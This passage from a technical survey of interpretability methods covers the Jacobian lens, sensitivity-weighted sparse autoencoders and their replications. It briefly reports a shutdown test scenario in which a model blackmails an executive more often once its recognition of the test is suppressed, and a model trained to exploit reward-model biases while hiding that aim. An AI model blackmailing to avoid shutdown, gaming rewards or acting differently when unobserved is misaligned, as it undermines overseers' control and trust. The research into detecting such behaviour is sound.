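Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the final residual stream at the same position or a later one. The average is over these pairs of positions in 1,000 texts of 128 tokens, although ten texts were enough to beat earlier methods. This gives one square matrix per layer, which describes how a small change to the residual stream at that layer affects the final stream on average.

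The J-lens vectors of layer ℓ are the rows of W_U J_ℓ, where W_U is the unembedding. Each token has one vector, which is the direction in which a small step most raises that token's score on average. To read an activation vector, one multiplies it by J_ℓ, applies the model's final normalisation and unembedding, and lists the highest-scoring tokens.

In a two-dimensional example, the unembedding rows are (4, 0) for "fire", (3, 1) for "flame" and (0, 5) for "camp". The later layers on average exchange the two coordinates, so J_ℓ has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the J-lens vectors are (0, 4), (1, 3) and (5, 0). For the activation vector (0.2, 1), they give scores of 4, 3.2 and 1, which rank "fire" first. The logit lens, which applies the unembedding directly to the activation, gives 0.8, 1.6 and 5, which rank "camp" first.

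This example leaves out the final normalisation. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) gives the exact score of a token with unembedding row u as the dot product of the activation h with J_ℓᵀΓu, divided by the root-mean-square size of J_ℓh. Γ is the diagonal matrix of the normalisation's learned scale factors. The divisor is the same for every token, so it doesn't affect their order, but Γ can. In an informal analysis of Google's Gemma-4-31B, Γ shrank some coordinates about 30 times more than others. Leaving Γ out produced leading directions that looked important, but steering the model along them had little effect.

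A vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so the J-lens vectors overlap and can't form an orthogonal basis like LIB's. This suits superposition, but it also means one can write the same activation in several ways. For example, with the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the activation (2, 1) equals both 2(1, 0) + (0, 1) and (1, 0) + (1, 1).

Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of nonnegative combinations of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25. It isn't a subspace, because the sum of two such combinations may need up to 50 J-lens vectors. The gradient pursuit algorithm chooses the J-lens vectors for a given activation and splits the activation into a J-space part and a remainder. In the middle layers, about 25 J-lens vectors were typically active at once. They explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions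 explained.

### Averaging before squaring

The sensitivity matrix M is the mean of JᵀJ, while the J-lens uses the mean of J. The two can disagree completely when the sign of an effect depends on the context. For example, a step along direction a might raise an output by 3 in half of all contexts and lower it by 3 in the rest, while a step along direction b always raises it by 1.

| Direction | Effect in half of contexts | Effect in the rest | Mean effect | Mean squared effect |
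|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | −3 | 0 | 9 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

M ranks a far above b, but a has no effect at all in the averaged Jacobian. In general, if J̄ is the mean Jacobian and v is a unit vector,

vᵀMv = ‖J̄v‖² + average of ‖(J − J̄)v‖²

The first term is the part of the effect that is the same everywhere, and the second is the part that varies. M includes both, while J̄ keeps only the consistent part.

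Effects can also cancel within one text because the algorithm adds up the gradients at all later positions. LIB used random signs to avoid this kind of cancellation.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the Jacobian for one text mixes the model's general disposition to say a word with whatever use that text makes of the concept. They average over many texts so that the text-specific effects cancel and the disposition remains. The J-lens can therefore miss directions that later layers use heavily but in different ways. For example, a direction that marks a statement as negated might make "safe" more likely in one text and less likely in another.

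The mean is also less sensitive than M to a few extreme inputs. If one input in a hundred has a Jacobian of size 10 and the rest have size 0.1, the rare input dominates M but contributes only about half of the mean when all the signs agree. The researchers found that some of their Jacobians were heavy-tailed, but using medians instead of means made little difference to the results.

An averaged direction could still have a reliable effect without being the best one in any context, even though Shafran and Geva found that the best direction for promoting a concept varied greatly between contexts. The test is whether moving activations along the averaged directions changes a model's behaviour in texts that weren't used to compute the average, and with steps larger than those a derivative strictly describes.

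### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ is the identity. The tuned lens, another earlier method, also uses a linear map for each layer, but it adds a constant and trains the map to match the model's final predictions.

The slope of the best linear fit can differ from the average derivative even in one dimension. Suppose x is equally likely to be 1 or −1 and the output is x³. The best straight line passes through both points with slope 1, but the derivative at each point is 3. If x instead has a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, the slope and the average derivative are both 3. This is a case of Stein's lemma, which says that for Gaussian inputs the mean gradient equals the slope of the best linear fit. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses a similar argument to relate the J-lens to the optimal linear readout, with correction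 terms for nonlinear layers and non-Gaussian activations. In a language model the output also depends on other positions, whose contents are correlated with the activation, so the best fit can reflect these correlations as well as the effect of changing the activation, which is all the derivative measures.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on six sets of prompts in which the model had to work out a concept that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, and checked how highly each lens ranked that concept. The J-lens did best on all six sets. It beat the logit lens modestly on two, including questions that take two steps of factual recall, and substantially on the other four, which covered translation, arithmetic, rhymes and typing errors. The tuned lens did worst. On one question, the J-lens tokens went from "color" to "Mars" to "red" in successive layers, while the tuned lens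 gave the answer, "red", from 38% of the way through the network onwards.

The J-lens was also the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, but the best predictor of an output need not reveal the steps that lead to it. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, notes in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* that versions of the J-lens that include only effects at the same position were just slightly better than the logit lens on these tests. Most of the improvement therefore comes from including effects on later positions.

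### Swapping one word's direction for another's

To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers swapped the activation's coefficients on two J-lens vectors, v and w. If the part of the activation in the plane of v and w is 3v + w, the swap changes it to v + 3w and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Swapping "soccer" for "rugby" changed its answer to rugby. For comparison, the researchers also built a vector for each concept without using the J-lens. They took the average activation just before the model responded to a request such as "Tell me about soccer" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each concept vector into a J-space part, made from up to 16 J-lens vectors, and a remainder, and scaled all the changes to the same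 size.

| Directions swapped | Trials with the new item in the model's top five outputs |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 88% |
| J-space part of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |

The J-space part held a median of only 6 to 7% of a concept vector's variance, so this result shows how poorly variance can predict influence. Much of the contrast follows from the definition, though. The J-lens vector for "rugby" is the direction that most raises the score of "rugby" on average, and the experiment measures whether "rugby" rises. Subtracting the J-space part removes much of what would have this effect. The result mainly confirms that the method works as designed, although it wasn't guaranteed, because an averaged derivative may not predict the effect of a large step in a particular text.

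Questions with an unstated intermediate step provide better evidence, because the swapped words are not the answers. The model answers 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. When the researchers swapped "spider" for "ant", it answered 6. Across 50 questions of this kind, these swaps produced the answer matching the new word in 70% of trials on both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and in 54% on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

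The vector for "spider" might still contain some of "8", in which case the swap would change the answer directly. To check, the researchers compared swaps of the intermediate concepts with swaps of the answers at different depths. The intermediate swaps took effect about 17% earlier in the network, as we would expect if later layers compute the answer from the intermediate concept.

They also built vectors for the intermediate concepts from average activations and split them as before. Over 90 questions, the J-space parts changed the answer in 61% of trials and the remainders in 28%. When the researchers held the relevant J-space coordinates at their original values, the remainders changed the answer in only 6% of trials. So the remainder mostly works by causing later layers to write the J-lens vectors. The J-space part also has a much smaller advantage here than in the naming experiment,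 where the definition favours it.

Arithmetic gives the clearest sign that later layers compute with these directions. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results are 21 and 42. Replacing 42 with 63 made the model's top answer 70 (63 + 7), while replacing 21 with 63 made it 133 (63 × 2 + 7). A vector that simply promoted one answer could not produce both results. However, swapping the original 4 or 17 had almost no effect, so the model seems to do the first addition outside the J-space.

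### One swap, many questions

If a J-lens vector represents a concept that many parts of the network use, a single swap for another concept's vector should change the answers to different questions. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the capital to Beijing, the language to Chinese and the continent to Asia. The full test covered countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions and twelve swaps for each category. The swap made the answer for the new concept the model's top output in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the swap's strength raised this to 101.

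The success rate varied widely between categories. Of the 76 successful swaps, 42 came from the 48 trials with countries, and none came from trials with number words. Outside the countries, the success rate was 24%. Failures were more common when the activation had little similarity to the original word's J-lens vector. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them along directions that don't match the vectors for number tokens. Swaps of numbers can work in some settings, as the arithmetic example shows.

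Swaps did not affect other tasks, even when the relevant word was present. Given a passage in Spanish, the model could name its language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the passage, or detect a switch to another language. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" at the question tokens changed the language it named to French and the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But the model still continued the passage in Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens lists at similar rates in all these tasks, so a word's presence doesn't show that the model is using it.

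The swap in this experiment left the passage tokens alone, so the model could have continued in Spanish by attending to them. A test with line lengths avoids this problem because the researchers changed every position. When the model continued a text with line breaks at a fixed width, no numbers appeared in the J-lens lists, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the next break. When they asked the model for the length of a line, numbers appeared and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. The model evidently has another representation of line length that the J-lens doesn't find.

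### Removing J-lens vectors

Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position in a range of middle layers. They kept the vectors for the model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the removal wouldn't just block its answer. With the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell to almost zero. Performance barely changed on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding an answer in a supplied text. Sonnet 4.5 with the vectors removed did worse than the intact Haiku 4.5 at translating, summarizing and writing sonnets. The removal affected maths problems much less when the model could write out its working.

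These results don't follow from the definition of the J-lens, which doesn't specify which tasks should depend on it. The researchers describe the unaffected tasks as automatic, but acknowledge that they can't predict whether a new task will need the J-space.

The effects of removing the vectors for chosen words are harder to interpret. In a test scenario where the model could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, the researchers removed the vectors for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "simulation". The share of responses that called the scenario a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 out of 180. The researchers conclude that recognising the test had helped to prevent blackmail. Nanda objects that the intervention also makes it harder for the model to write these words, and that whether the model writes that it is being tested affects what it writes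 next.

### Connections to the weights

The researchers tested how J-lens vectors interact with the weights by feeding each vector on its own into the next MLP layer and comparing the size of the output with that for a random direction. In the middle layers, the J-lens vectors produced outputs up to about ten times as large. For the directions along which individual neurons write, the outputs were about as large as for random directions.

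Part of this advantage is built in. The next MLP layer adds its output to the stream, so the Jacobian at one input is J′(I + B), where B is the MLP's own Jacobian and J′ covers everything after it. The J-lens vector for a token with unembedding row u averages terms of the form

(I + Bᵀ)J′ᵀu

The term with Bᵀ is a combination of the directions the MLP reads. Passing any output direction back through the network gives a vector that leans towards these directions, whether or not the output direction belongs to a word. Random directions and neuron directions don't lean this way. A fairer control would pass random output directions back through J_ℓ.

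Two other findings are harder to explain this way. Some SAE directions, which come from activations without gradients, aligned closely with a few J-lens vectors, and in the early middle layers the MLP amplified these SAE directions even more than the J-lens vectors. J-lens vectors were also a much better match than random directions for the directions along which earlier MLP layers write. Jacobians of later layers contain no information about the weights of earlier layers, so the definition of J-lens vectors doesn't produce this match directly.

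The researchers also identified the 1% of middle-layer attention heads that best copied J-lens vectors from one position to another. Switching these heads off changed the model's top prediction at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. But in another test, the researchers added a J-lens vector to the user's message and asked the model whether it noticed an implanted thought. The model named the right word 54% of the time with the heads on and 9% with them off. An effect this specific suggests that the heads carry J-space content.

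### Words as labels

Each J-lens vector is labeled with the token it promotes on average, so nobody has to guess its meaning from examples, as they would with singular vectors or LIB features. But every token has a vector, including tokens that the model never uses as concepts. The labels also don't guarantee that the list of tokens for an activation makes sense. Gurnee and colleagues report that it usually does in the middle layers, but they found some lists they couldn't interpret and did not measure how common these are.

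Some J-lens lists contained information that was missing from the model's output. Anthropic had previously trained a model to exploit biases in reward models, the systems that score responses during training, and to hide this aim from users. "Reward" and "bias" repeatedly appeared among the top 25 J-lens tokens as the model began to answer, even for questions such as 17 times 23. Neither word appeared in a comparison model, or in the hidden-aim model when the logit lens was used instead.

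The lens can also correct a feature label inferred from examples. One SAE feature was most active on technical prose, such as a measurement of the Hubble constant, but its J-lens tokens included "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious". The texts included hoaxes and April Fools' papers. Suppressing the feature in the blackmail scenario reduced the number of responses in which the model recognised a test from 28 to 10 out of 50, which supports the J-lens label.

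The J-lens has vectors only for single tokens, which is a serious restriction. "Blackmail" appears only as "black", and "photosynthesis" as "phot". To get directions for whole words, the researchers averaged the activations just before a word and whitened the result, which by Stein's lemma approximates an averaged gradient. These directions worked about equally well for words of one to four tokens, while J-lens vectors became much worse as words got longer. But like the tuned lens, the whole-word directions sometimes skipped the intermediate concepts and showed the answer too early.

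A list also leaves out the relations between concepts. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to many different thoughts. *A Bag of Concepts?* (2026) tested whether the J-space records which concept fills which role, and found that J-lens lists followed the model's own reports of the roles instead of the underlying assignments. Two situations with the same concepts in different roles could therefore look the same in the lists.

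In roughly the first third of the network, the lists are mostly noise. The J-lens vectors there lie close to a small subspace, so different tokens have similar directions. The researchers leave open whether early layers lack concepts that the model could put into words, or whether the averaged Jacobian fails to find them because the final layer is too far away. The J-lens makes more layers readable with the unembedding, but it doesn't remove the problem that Manvi and Tajreen found in early layers.

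### Reviews and replications

Gurnee and colleagues interpret the J-space as a global workspace, which in neuroscience means a small shared store that many brain processes can read. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), neuroscientists who study global workspace theory, see several close parallels with the human workspace, but they also discuss the limits of these parallels and propose further tests.

Nanda thinks the experiments are strong evidence that models store intermediate results along consistent directions, and treats the J-lens as a rough way to find those directions. On this view, it should miss some concepts and produce some false positives, so it is better for suggesting hypotheses than confirming them. With Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, Nanda reproduced several of the findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 texts. But on some of their prompts, swapping the answer worked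 about as well as swapping the intermediate concept, so the evidence from timing was less clear than in Claude.

The J-lens also listed Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" after ambiguous sentences, such as a line that could be prose or verse. Steering against these tokens made the model less likely to work out the context. The results are preliminary, but they show how the vocabulary limits what the lens can find. An English tokenizer has no single token for this idea, so a J-lens limited to its vocabulary couldn't have listed it.

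*JLence*, an independent reproduction on four Qwen and Gemma models with up to 9 billion parameters, confirmed the readouts but not the selective effects. When a question identified France only through the Eiffel Tower, "Paris" topped the J-lens list in Gemma-2-9B six layers before it topped the logit lens list. Swapping "France" for "China" changed the answers for capital, language, continent and currency. But the same swap also changed the answer for Germany's capital from Berlin to Beijing. This did not happen in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

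Swapping Spanish for French in these models changed both the named language and the continuation. Removing J-space directions from Gemma-2-9B lowered multi-step reasoning by 35.6%, but removing random directions lowered it by 31.8%. On tasks classed as automatic, removing random directions lowered performance more (42.9%) than removing J-space directions (17.4%). This test removed 40 fixed directions instead of choosing new ones at each position, so it doesn't exactly replicate Anthropic's. A version on the Qwen models that chose new directions at each position also failed to impair reasoning selectively.

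*JLence* attributes the difference mainly to model size. This is plausible because Anthropic tested only large models. Neuronpedia, a website that offers J-lenses for 36 open models, also notes that swaps easily overshoot in smaller ones. But size may not be the whole explanation. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) reran eleven groups of Anthropic's experiments on three models, including some that pass activations through the same layers repeatedly. The models succeeded on different groups, and these differences did not follow model size.

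Other researchers use J-lens vectors as labels. For example, *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) describes directions for a model's persona as sparse sums of these vectors. The vectors can also be used to change a model's behaviour, but *iLens* (2026), which introduces another method for decoding and editing activations, reports higher average scores than the J-lens in intervention tests on several open models.

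## Sparse dictionaries trained on downstream effect

J-lens vectors can outnumber a layer's dimensions, but each one must correspond to a token. A sparse autoencoder learns its directions, so it has no such limit. It describes an activation vector f by a list of feature activations c, most of them zero, and rebuilds the vector from its dictionary directions dᵢ and a constant b:

f_rec = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + b

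Ordinary training minimises

‖f − f_rec‖² + φ × (c₁ + c₂ + …)

The second term pushes feature activations towards zero. A TopK SAE drops this term and keeps only the k largest activations. The first term penalizes an error of a given length equally in every direction, whether or not later layers respond to that direction.

For example, suppose f = (3, 1) and the SAE can use only one direction, horizontal or vertical. Keeping the horizontal direction leaves the error (0, 1), with squared length 1, and keeping the vertical one leaves (3, 0), with squared length 9. Ordinary training therefore selects the horizontal direction. But if the sensitivity matrix M is diagonal with entries 0.1 and 4, the error (0, 1) changes the output by about 4 in squared terms and the error (3, 0) by about 0.9, so keeping the vertical direction preserves the output better.

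Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, found that the length of a random change to a layer's activations was only weakly correlated with the resulting change in the model's loss. The effect could vary by three orders of magnitude depending on the direction of the change. Gradients predicted the effect better, especially for small changes and in later layers. *The Geometric Wall* (2026) calls this problem an "objective-metric mismatch".

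### End-to-end training

The most direct remedy is to train the SAE on the model's output. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replaced f with f_rec, ran the rest of the model with its weights frozen, and minimised

KL(ŷ, y) + φ × (c₁ + c₂ + …)

Here y is the model's original prediction and ŷ is its prediction from the reconstruction. For a small error e, the KL divergence is approximately ½eᵀJᵀFJe, the measure that Shafran and Geva tested. End-to-end training therefore weights each error by the model's sensitivity at that input, and it also accounts for errors too large for this approximation to hold.

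A reconstruction could give the right prediction for the wrong reasons, by causing later layers to compute it differently. Braun and colleagues therefore also trained a version with an extra term:

(β / (L − ℓ)) × Σₖ ‖f̂ₖ − fₖ‖²

The SAE is at layer ℓ of L, and the sum compares the activations at each later layer k with and without the SAE. They trained all three types on GPT-2 small and compared SAEs from layer 6 that raised the model's loss by similar amounts:

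| Training | Features active per token | Features in use overall | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Both end-to-end versions needed far fewer features per token than the ordinary SAE. At equal sparsity, they raised the loss by less than 45% as much. A larger dictionary or twice as much data did not noticeably help the ordinary SAE. End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

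The improvement in loss is unsurprising, because end-to-end training optimises something very close to it. Later activations are a more independent check, and the plain end-to-end SAE's reconstructions led to activations much further from the originals than the ordinary SAE's did. Training the end-to-end SAE with another random seed also gave quite different features, so many dictionaries can evidently match the output. The version with the extra term largely solved both problems.

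Lee and Heimersheim found that steps along end-to-end SAE directions had no more effect than steps along ordinary SAE directions. The freedom to use other pathways may also explain this result. According to Olmo and colleagues, Lee and Heimersheim suspected that end-to-end SAEs use parts of the space that activations don't normally occupy.

A later result suggests that ordinary SAEs may need only a small correction. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on reconstruction error and switched to a mixed loss for only the last 25 million tokens:

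½ × (‖f − f_rec‖² + α × KL)

The factor α is reset at every step to make the two terms equal. Training this way reduced the gap in loss between the original model and the model with the SAE by 20 to 50%. On Gemma-2-2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training at three of four sparsity levels, in about half the time. A rank-two correction to the SAE's weights, which adds only two read-write pairs to a matrix, captured more than half of the benefit. Much of the damage ordinary SAEs do to predictions therefore comes from a simple error that can be corrected without a new set of features.

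### Selecting features with gradients

Olmo and colleagues kept reconstruction error as the loss but changed how a TopK SAE chooses its features. If zᵢ is the value the encoder assigns to feature i, their gradient SAE keeps the k features with the highest scores

zᵢ × (1 + β|dᵢ · ∇ℒ|)

where ∇ℒ is the gradient of the model's loss with respect to f. The product of zᵢ and |dᵢ · ∇ℒ| estimates how much the loss would change if the feature were switched off.

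The gradient SAE uses a β of 100,000 because the gradients are tiny. Suppose one feature has the value 3 and a gradient of 0.00001 along its direction, and another has the value 2 and a gradient of 0.00003. An ordinary TopK SAE ranks the first feature higher, but the gradient SAE gives them scores of 6 and 8, so it ranks the second higher. Features that the SAE doesn't select receive no training signal for that input, so over time the dictionary shifts towards directions with large effects.

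In GPT-2 small, the new SAEs raised the model's loss slightly less than TopK SAEs with equal sparsity did. With 32 active features per token, 34% of their features were inactive over a test period, compared with 43% for TopK and 29% for end-to-end SAEs. However, the model's loss depends on the actual next token, so the selection rule uses information that an ordinary SAE doesn't have. This could account for part of the improvement in loss.

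The larger gain was in steering. For each feature, Olmo and colleagues used the unembedding to find the tokens its direction points towards most, added the direction to activations in unrelated texts, and measured the change in those tokens' probabilities. The average increase was over five times as large for the gradient SAE's features as for TopK features, and other tokens' probabilities changed less. The strongest features in the two SAEs had similar effects, but the gradient SAE had a higher average because fewer of its features failed to affect their tokens.

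### Sparse connections between two dictionaries

End-to-end and gradient SAEs take account of how features affect the output, but a feature could still depend on hundreds of features in the layer before. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, addressed this by training two SAEs together, one on an MLP layer's input x and one on its output y. Their loss is

‖x − x_rec‖² + ‖y − y_rec‖² + (λ/k²) × Σᵢⱼ |Jᵢⱼ|

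up to constant factors. Jᵢⱼ is the derivative of output feature i with respect to input feature j, so the last term favours dictionaries in which each output feature depends on few input features. Like the rule that would separate the two ReLUs in the example where LIB fails, it adds absolute values instead of squares.

With 32,000 features in each dictionary, J has about a billion entries per token. But both SAEs keep only k features active, so the method needs only the k² entries that connect active features, or 1,024 when k is 32. In one test, a pair of Jacobian SAEs took 72 minutes to train and a single ordinary SAE took 33, so the penalty added little to the time needed to train two.

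In Pythia-410M, a moderate penalty made the Jacobian much sparser and increased the model's loss only slightly. A strong penalty damaged the reconstructions, almost entirely those of the MLP's output. When Farnik and colleagues trained SAEs on a copy of the model with random weights, the Jacobians were less sparse and the penalty made less difference. This is good evidence that the sparsity reflects something the model learned, because a penalty that could make any network look sparse would have worked as well on the random copy.

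A small derivative doesn't guarantee that a large change has no effect. In a test of this, active input features were lowered by 1, compared with a typical value of 2.5. The Jacobian predicted the size of the change in an output feature almost exactly in 97.7% of cases. This result is compatible with the evidence for stable regions, because the test covered one MLP layer, while the flat regions and sudden jumps appear over many layers.

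### Live and quiet directions

*Shaped SAEs* (October 2026) applies downstream sensitivity before training the dictionary. It first computes the SVD of the averaged Jacobian, the matrix behind the J-lens, using 1,000 texts of at most 64 tokens. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the singular values fall rapidly, so a small number of the 2,304 directions account for most of the average effect on the final layer.

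The method calls the r read directions with the largest gains "live" and the rest "quiet". If the columns of V_live are the live directions, the projection

f_live = V_live V_liveᵀ f

removes the quiet part of the activation. The main experiments used r = 1,536, which removes the third of the directions with the lowest gains.

The researchers first tested the projection without an SAE, on two benchmarks that measure how well a simple classifier can recognise a concept from a few coordinates. On the 36 tasks from SAEBench, which include classifying news topics and review sentiment, f_live beat the original activations in both layers and at all four values of r tested, from 768 to 1,792. On the 113 datasets of SAE Probes, the two were about equal in layer 12, and f_live was slightly better in layer 20. These comparisons don't show that sensitivity is the reason for the improvement. Projecting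 onto the leading 1,536 PCA directions, or 1,536 random ones, would be a useful control.

They then trained a new type of SAE, the matched filter SAE, on both the original and the projected activations. It works in three steps:

1. Transform the activation with a learned matrix and constant, z = W_e f + b_e.
2. Compute max(dⱼ·z, 0) for every dictionary direction dⱼ, each of length one, and keep the k largest values as the feature activations cⱼ.
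3. Add up the selected directions and transform back, f_rec = W_d(Σⱼ cⱼdⱼ) + b_d.

In communication theory, a matched filter detects a known signal by comparing the input with that signal. It works best when the noise is equally strong in every direction, and the first matrix can learn to whiten the activations to help meet this condition. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a small penalty on the size of the active features. For projected activations, the error includes only live directions.

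On SAEBench, both versions beat the available TopK and Gemma Scope SAEs in both layers, with either 40 or 80 active features. But projecting the activations first made a consistent difference only in layer 12 with 80 active features, so most of the gain came from the new SAE design, which doesn't use gradients. On SAE Probes, the gains over the standard SAEs were marginal, and in layer 20 an existing Matryoshka SAE with a larger dictionary did better than the new SAEs of the same size. The standard SAEs differed in their training data, so the comparisons are approximate.

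The projection made the SAE less faithful to the model's output. The next table shows how much of the model's performance remained when the researchers replaced its activations. The intact model scores 100%, and the model with those activations set to zero scores 0%.

| Layer, active features | SAE on original activations | SAE on live part only | SAE on live part, exact quiet part restored | Exact live part, no SAE |
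|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 40 | 98% | 93% | 99% | 95% |
| 12, 80 | 99% | 94% | 99% | 95% |
| 20, 40 | 97% | 89% | 99% | 92% |
| 20, 80 | 98% | 90% | 99% | 92% |

Removing the quiet third of the directions lowered the score by 5 to 8 percentage points, even without an SAE. Compressing the full activation to 40 or 80 features lowered it by only 1 to 3 points, so the model clearly uses the quiet directions. Restoring them brought the score to 99%, but this requires supplying 768 exact numbers for every token along with the SAE's features.

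*Shaped SAEs* cautions that quiet directions may carry meaning and may matter in particular contexts or at intermediate layers. One reason is that a direction can have strong effects in each context that cancel in the averaged Jacobian, and it would then count as quiet. Splitting the space by the eigenvectors of M would keep such a direction.

### Tests of interpretability

None of these methods has clearly made features easier for people to understand. Olmo and colleagues ran the only test with human judges, in which three people rated 384 features without knowing which SAE each came from. The raters found gradient and TopK features about equally interpretable, and end-to-end features slightly less so. Farnik and colleagues used a language model as the judge and found that Jacobian and ordinary SAEs scored about the same.

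Braun and colleagues had one language model explain about 200 features from each SAE and another use the explanations to predict when the features would be active. Among SAEs with similar sparsity, the end-to-end version with the extra term scored no better than the ordinary one. Among SAEs with a similar effect on the model's loss, it scored higher in two of three layers. But in that second comparison the ordinary SAEs had about twice as many active features per token, so the advantage may come from sparsity rather than from the directions.

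Full end-to-end training may make features less useful. Karvonen found that it lowered scores on several SAEBench tests, including one that checks whether changing features can alter where the model says a city is without altering which language it says is spoken there. Brief end-to-end fine-tuning gave mixed results. Karvonen suggests that end-to-end training suffers because it processes consecutive tokens together instead of shuffling them, although changing the batch size during fine-tuning made little difference. He also suggests that the features may be more faithful to the model's computations but harder to interpret, because those computations are themselves entangled.

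The probing tests in *Shaped SAEs* measure whether a feature's activation reveals that a concept is present. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) compared probes and gradients as predictors of the effect of removing a feature. Gradients predicted the direction of the effect in 91 to 97% of cases, and probes in only 17 to 35%, worse than chance. A high probing score is therefore weak evidence of what later layers do with a feature. Features chosen by gradient also had larger effects on new prompts than features chosen by probe, so an analyst can use downstream sensitivity to pick features from an existing SAE without retraining it. *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly notes that the model's own later weights may be unable to use reconstructions from SAEs trained to preserve what new linear readouts can recover.

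### Extending LIB to more directions than dimensions

Bushnaq and colleagues wanted a version of LIB for overcomplete bases, which have more directions than the layer has dimensions. End-to-end SAEs appeared in the same month, so they were not a response to this, but Dan Braun and Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill worked on both projects at Apollo Research. Each of the later methods does only part of what LIB was meant to do.

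LIB was meant to drop variation that doesn't affect later layers and to make features in adjacent layers interact sparsely. End-to-end SAEs drop this variation. For example, Braun and colleagues found a direction with little effect on the output that the ordinary SAE reproduced faithfully and the end-to-end version with the extra term did not. But the end-to-end loss doesn't discourage dense interactions. Jacobian SAEs make interactions sparse across one MLP layer at a time, but they must still reconstruct the whole input and output, including parts that don't affect later layers. *Shaped SAEs* drops directions based on their average effect and doesn't consider interactions between features.

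These methods also depend on the layer's coordinates, unlike the interaction basis. Rescaling one coordinate and adjusting the weights to match changes the reconstruction error, the live directions and the lengths of the dictionary directions.

One could combine the two partial solutions by training a dictionary at every layer with both an end-to-end loss and a Jacobian penalty. It is unclear whether people could understand the result, since the much sparser interactions of Jacobian SAEs did not make their features more interpretable.

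## How each basis changes with the input distribution

Computing any of these bases, except the SVD of a weight matrix, requires choosing some inputs. For the same network, a basis computed from encyclopaedia articles may differ from one computed from program code. The types of basis differ in where the inputs enter the calculation and in how they change if someone rescales one of the layer's coordinates and adjusts the weights to keep the network's function the same.

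| Basis | What the inputs supply | Effect of rescaling a coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Singular vectors of a weight matrix | Nothing | Directions change |
| Eigenvectors of M | The average of JᵀJ | Directions change |
| Interaction basis and LIB | The averages G and M | Coordinates stay the same, except at the last layer |
| J-lens | The average of J | Token scores stay the same, but swaps and removals change |
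| SVD of the Jacobian at one input | A single J | Directions change |

Only some uses of the J-lens depend on the layer's coordinates. If f becomes Rf, the averaged Jacobian J becomes JR⁻¹, so the product Jf and the token scores computed from it don't change. Swapping or removing J-lens vectors does depend on the coordinates, because both operations use lengths and angles in the layer.

Golden computes a new matrix for every text. The methods that average give more weight to common kinds of input, so their bases depend on the mixture. For example, suppose a layer's Jacobian is diagonal, with entries 3 and 1 on code and 1 and 3 on prose. The horizontal direction ranks first on code and the vertical one on prose. In an equal mixture, the averaged Jacobian has two entries of 2 and M has two entries of 5, so neither determines any axes. With 60% code, the entries become 2.2 and 1.8 for the averaged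 Jacobian and 5.8 and 4.2 for M, and the horizontal direction ranks first. The interaction basis can also rotate, as it did when the two inputs in the earlier example exchanged variances.

Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, give a larger version of this example, in which every matrix has the same steeply falling gains but the gains of their average are all equal. They also computed 768 Jacobians for each of four language models, using text that included Wikipedia in six languages, code, mathematics, dialogue and contracts. They use these to illustrate that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians averaged.

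### The price of leaving data out

The singular vectors of a weight matrix are the same for any inputs, but they depend on how the network's function is written down. Folding the normalisation factors into the weights can change the read directions, and the change can be large when the factors are as uneven as in Gemma-4-31B. Always folding them in removes this source of variation.

Folding leaves the scale of the hidden neurons arbitrary. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that multiplying all the weights into a ReLU neuron by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number doesn't change the network's behaviour. Suppose an MLP input matrix has rows (3, 0) and (0, 2), so its strongest read direction is horizontal. Doubling the second row and halving that neuron's outgoing weights changes the rows to (3, 0) and (0, 4), which makes the strongest read direction vertical.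 M at the layer's input stays the same because it includes the outgoing weights.

Attention heads have a similar freedom, since only the product of the value and output matrices affects the result. Researchers avoid the problem by decomposing the product, but the nonlinearity in an MLP layer prevents this.

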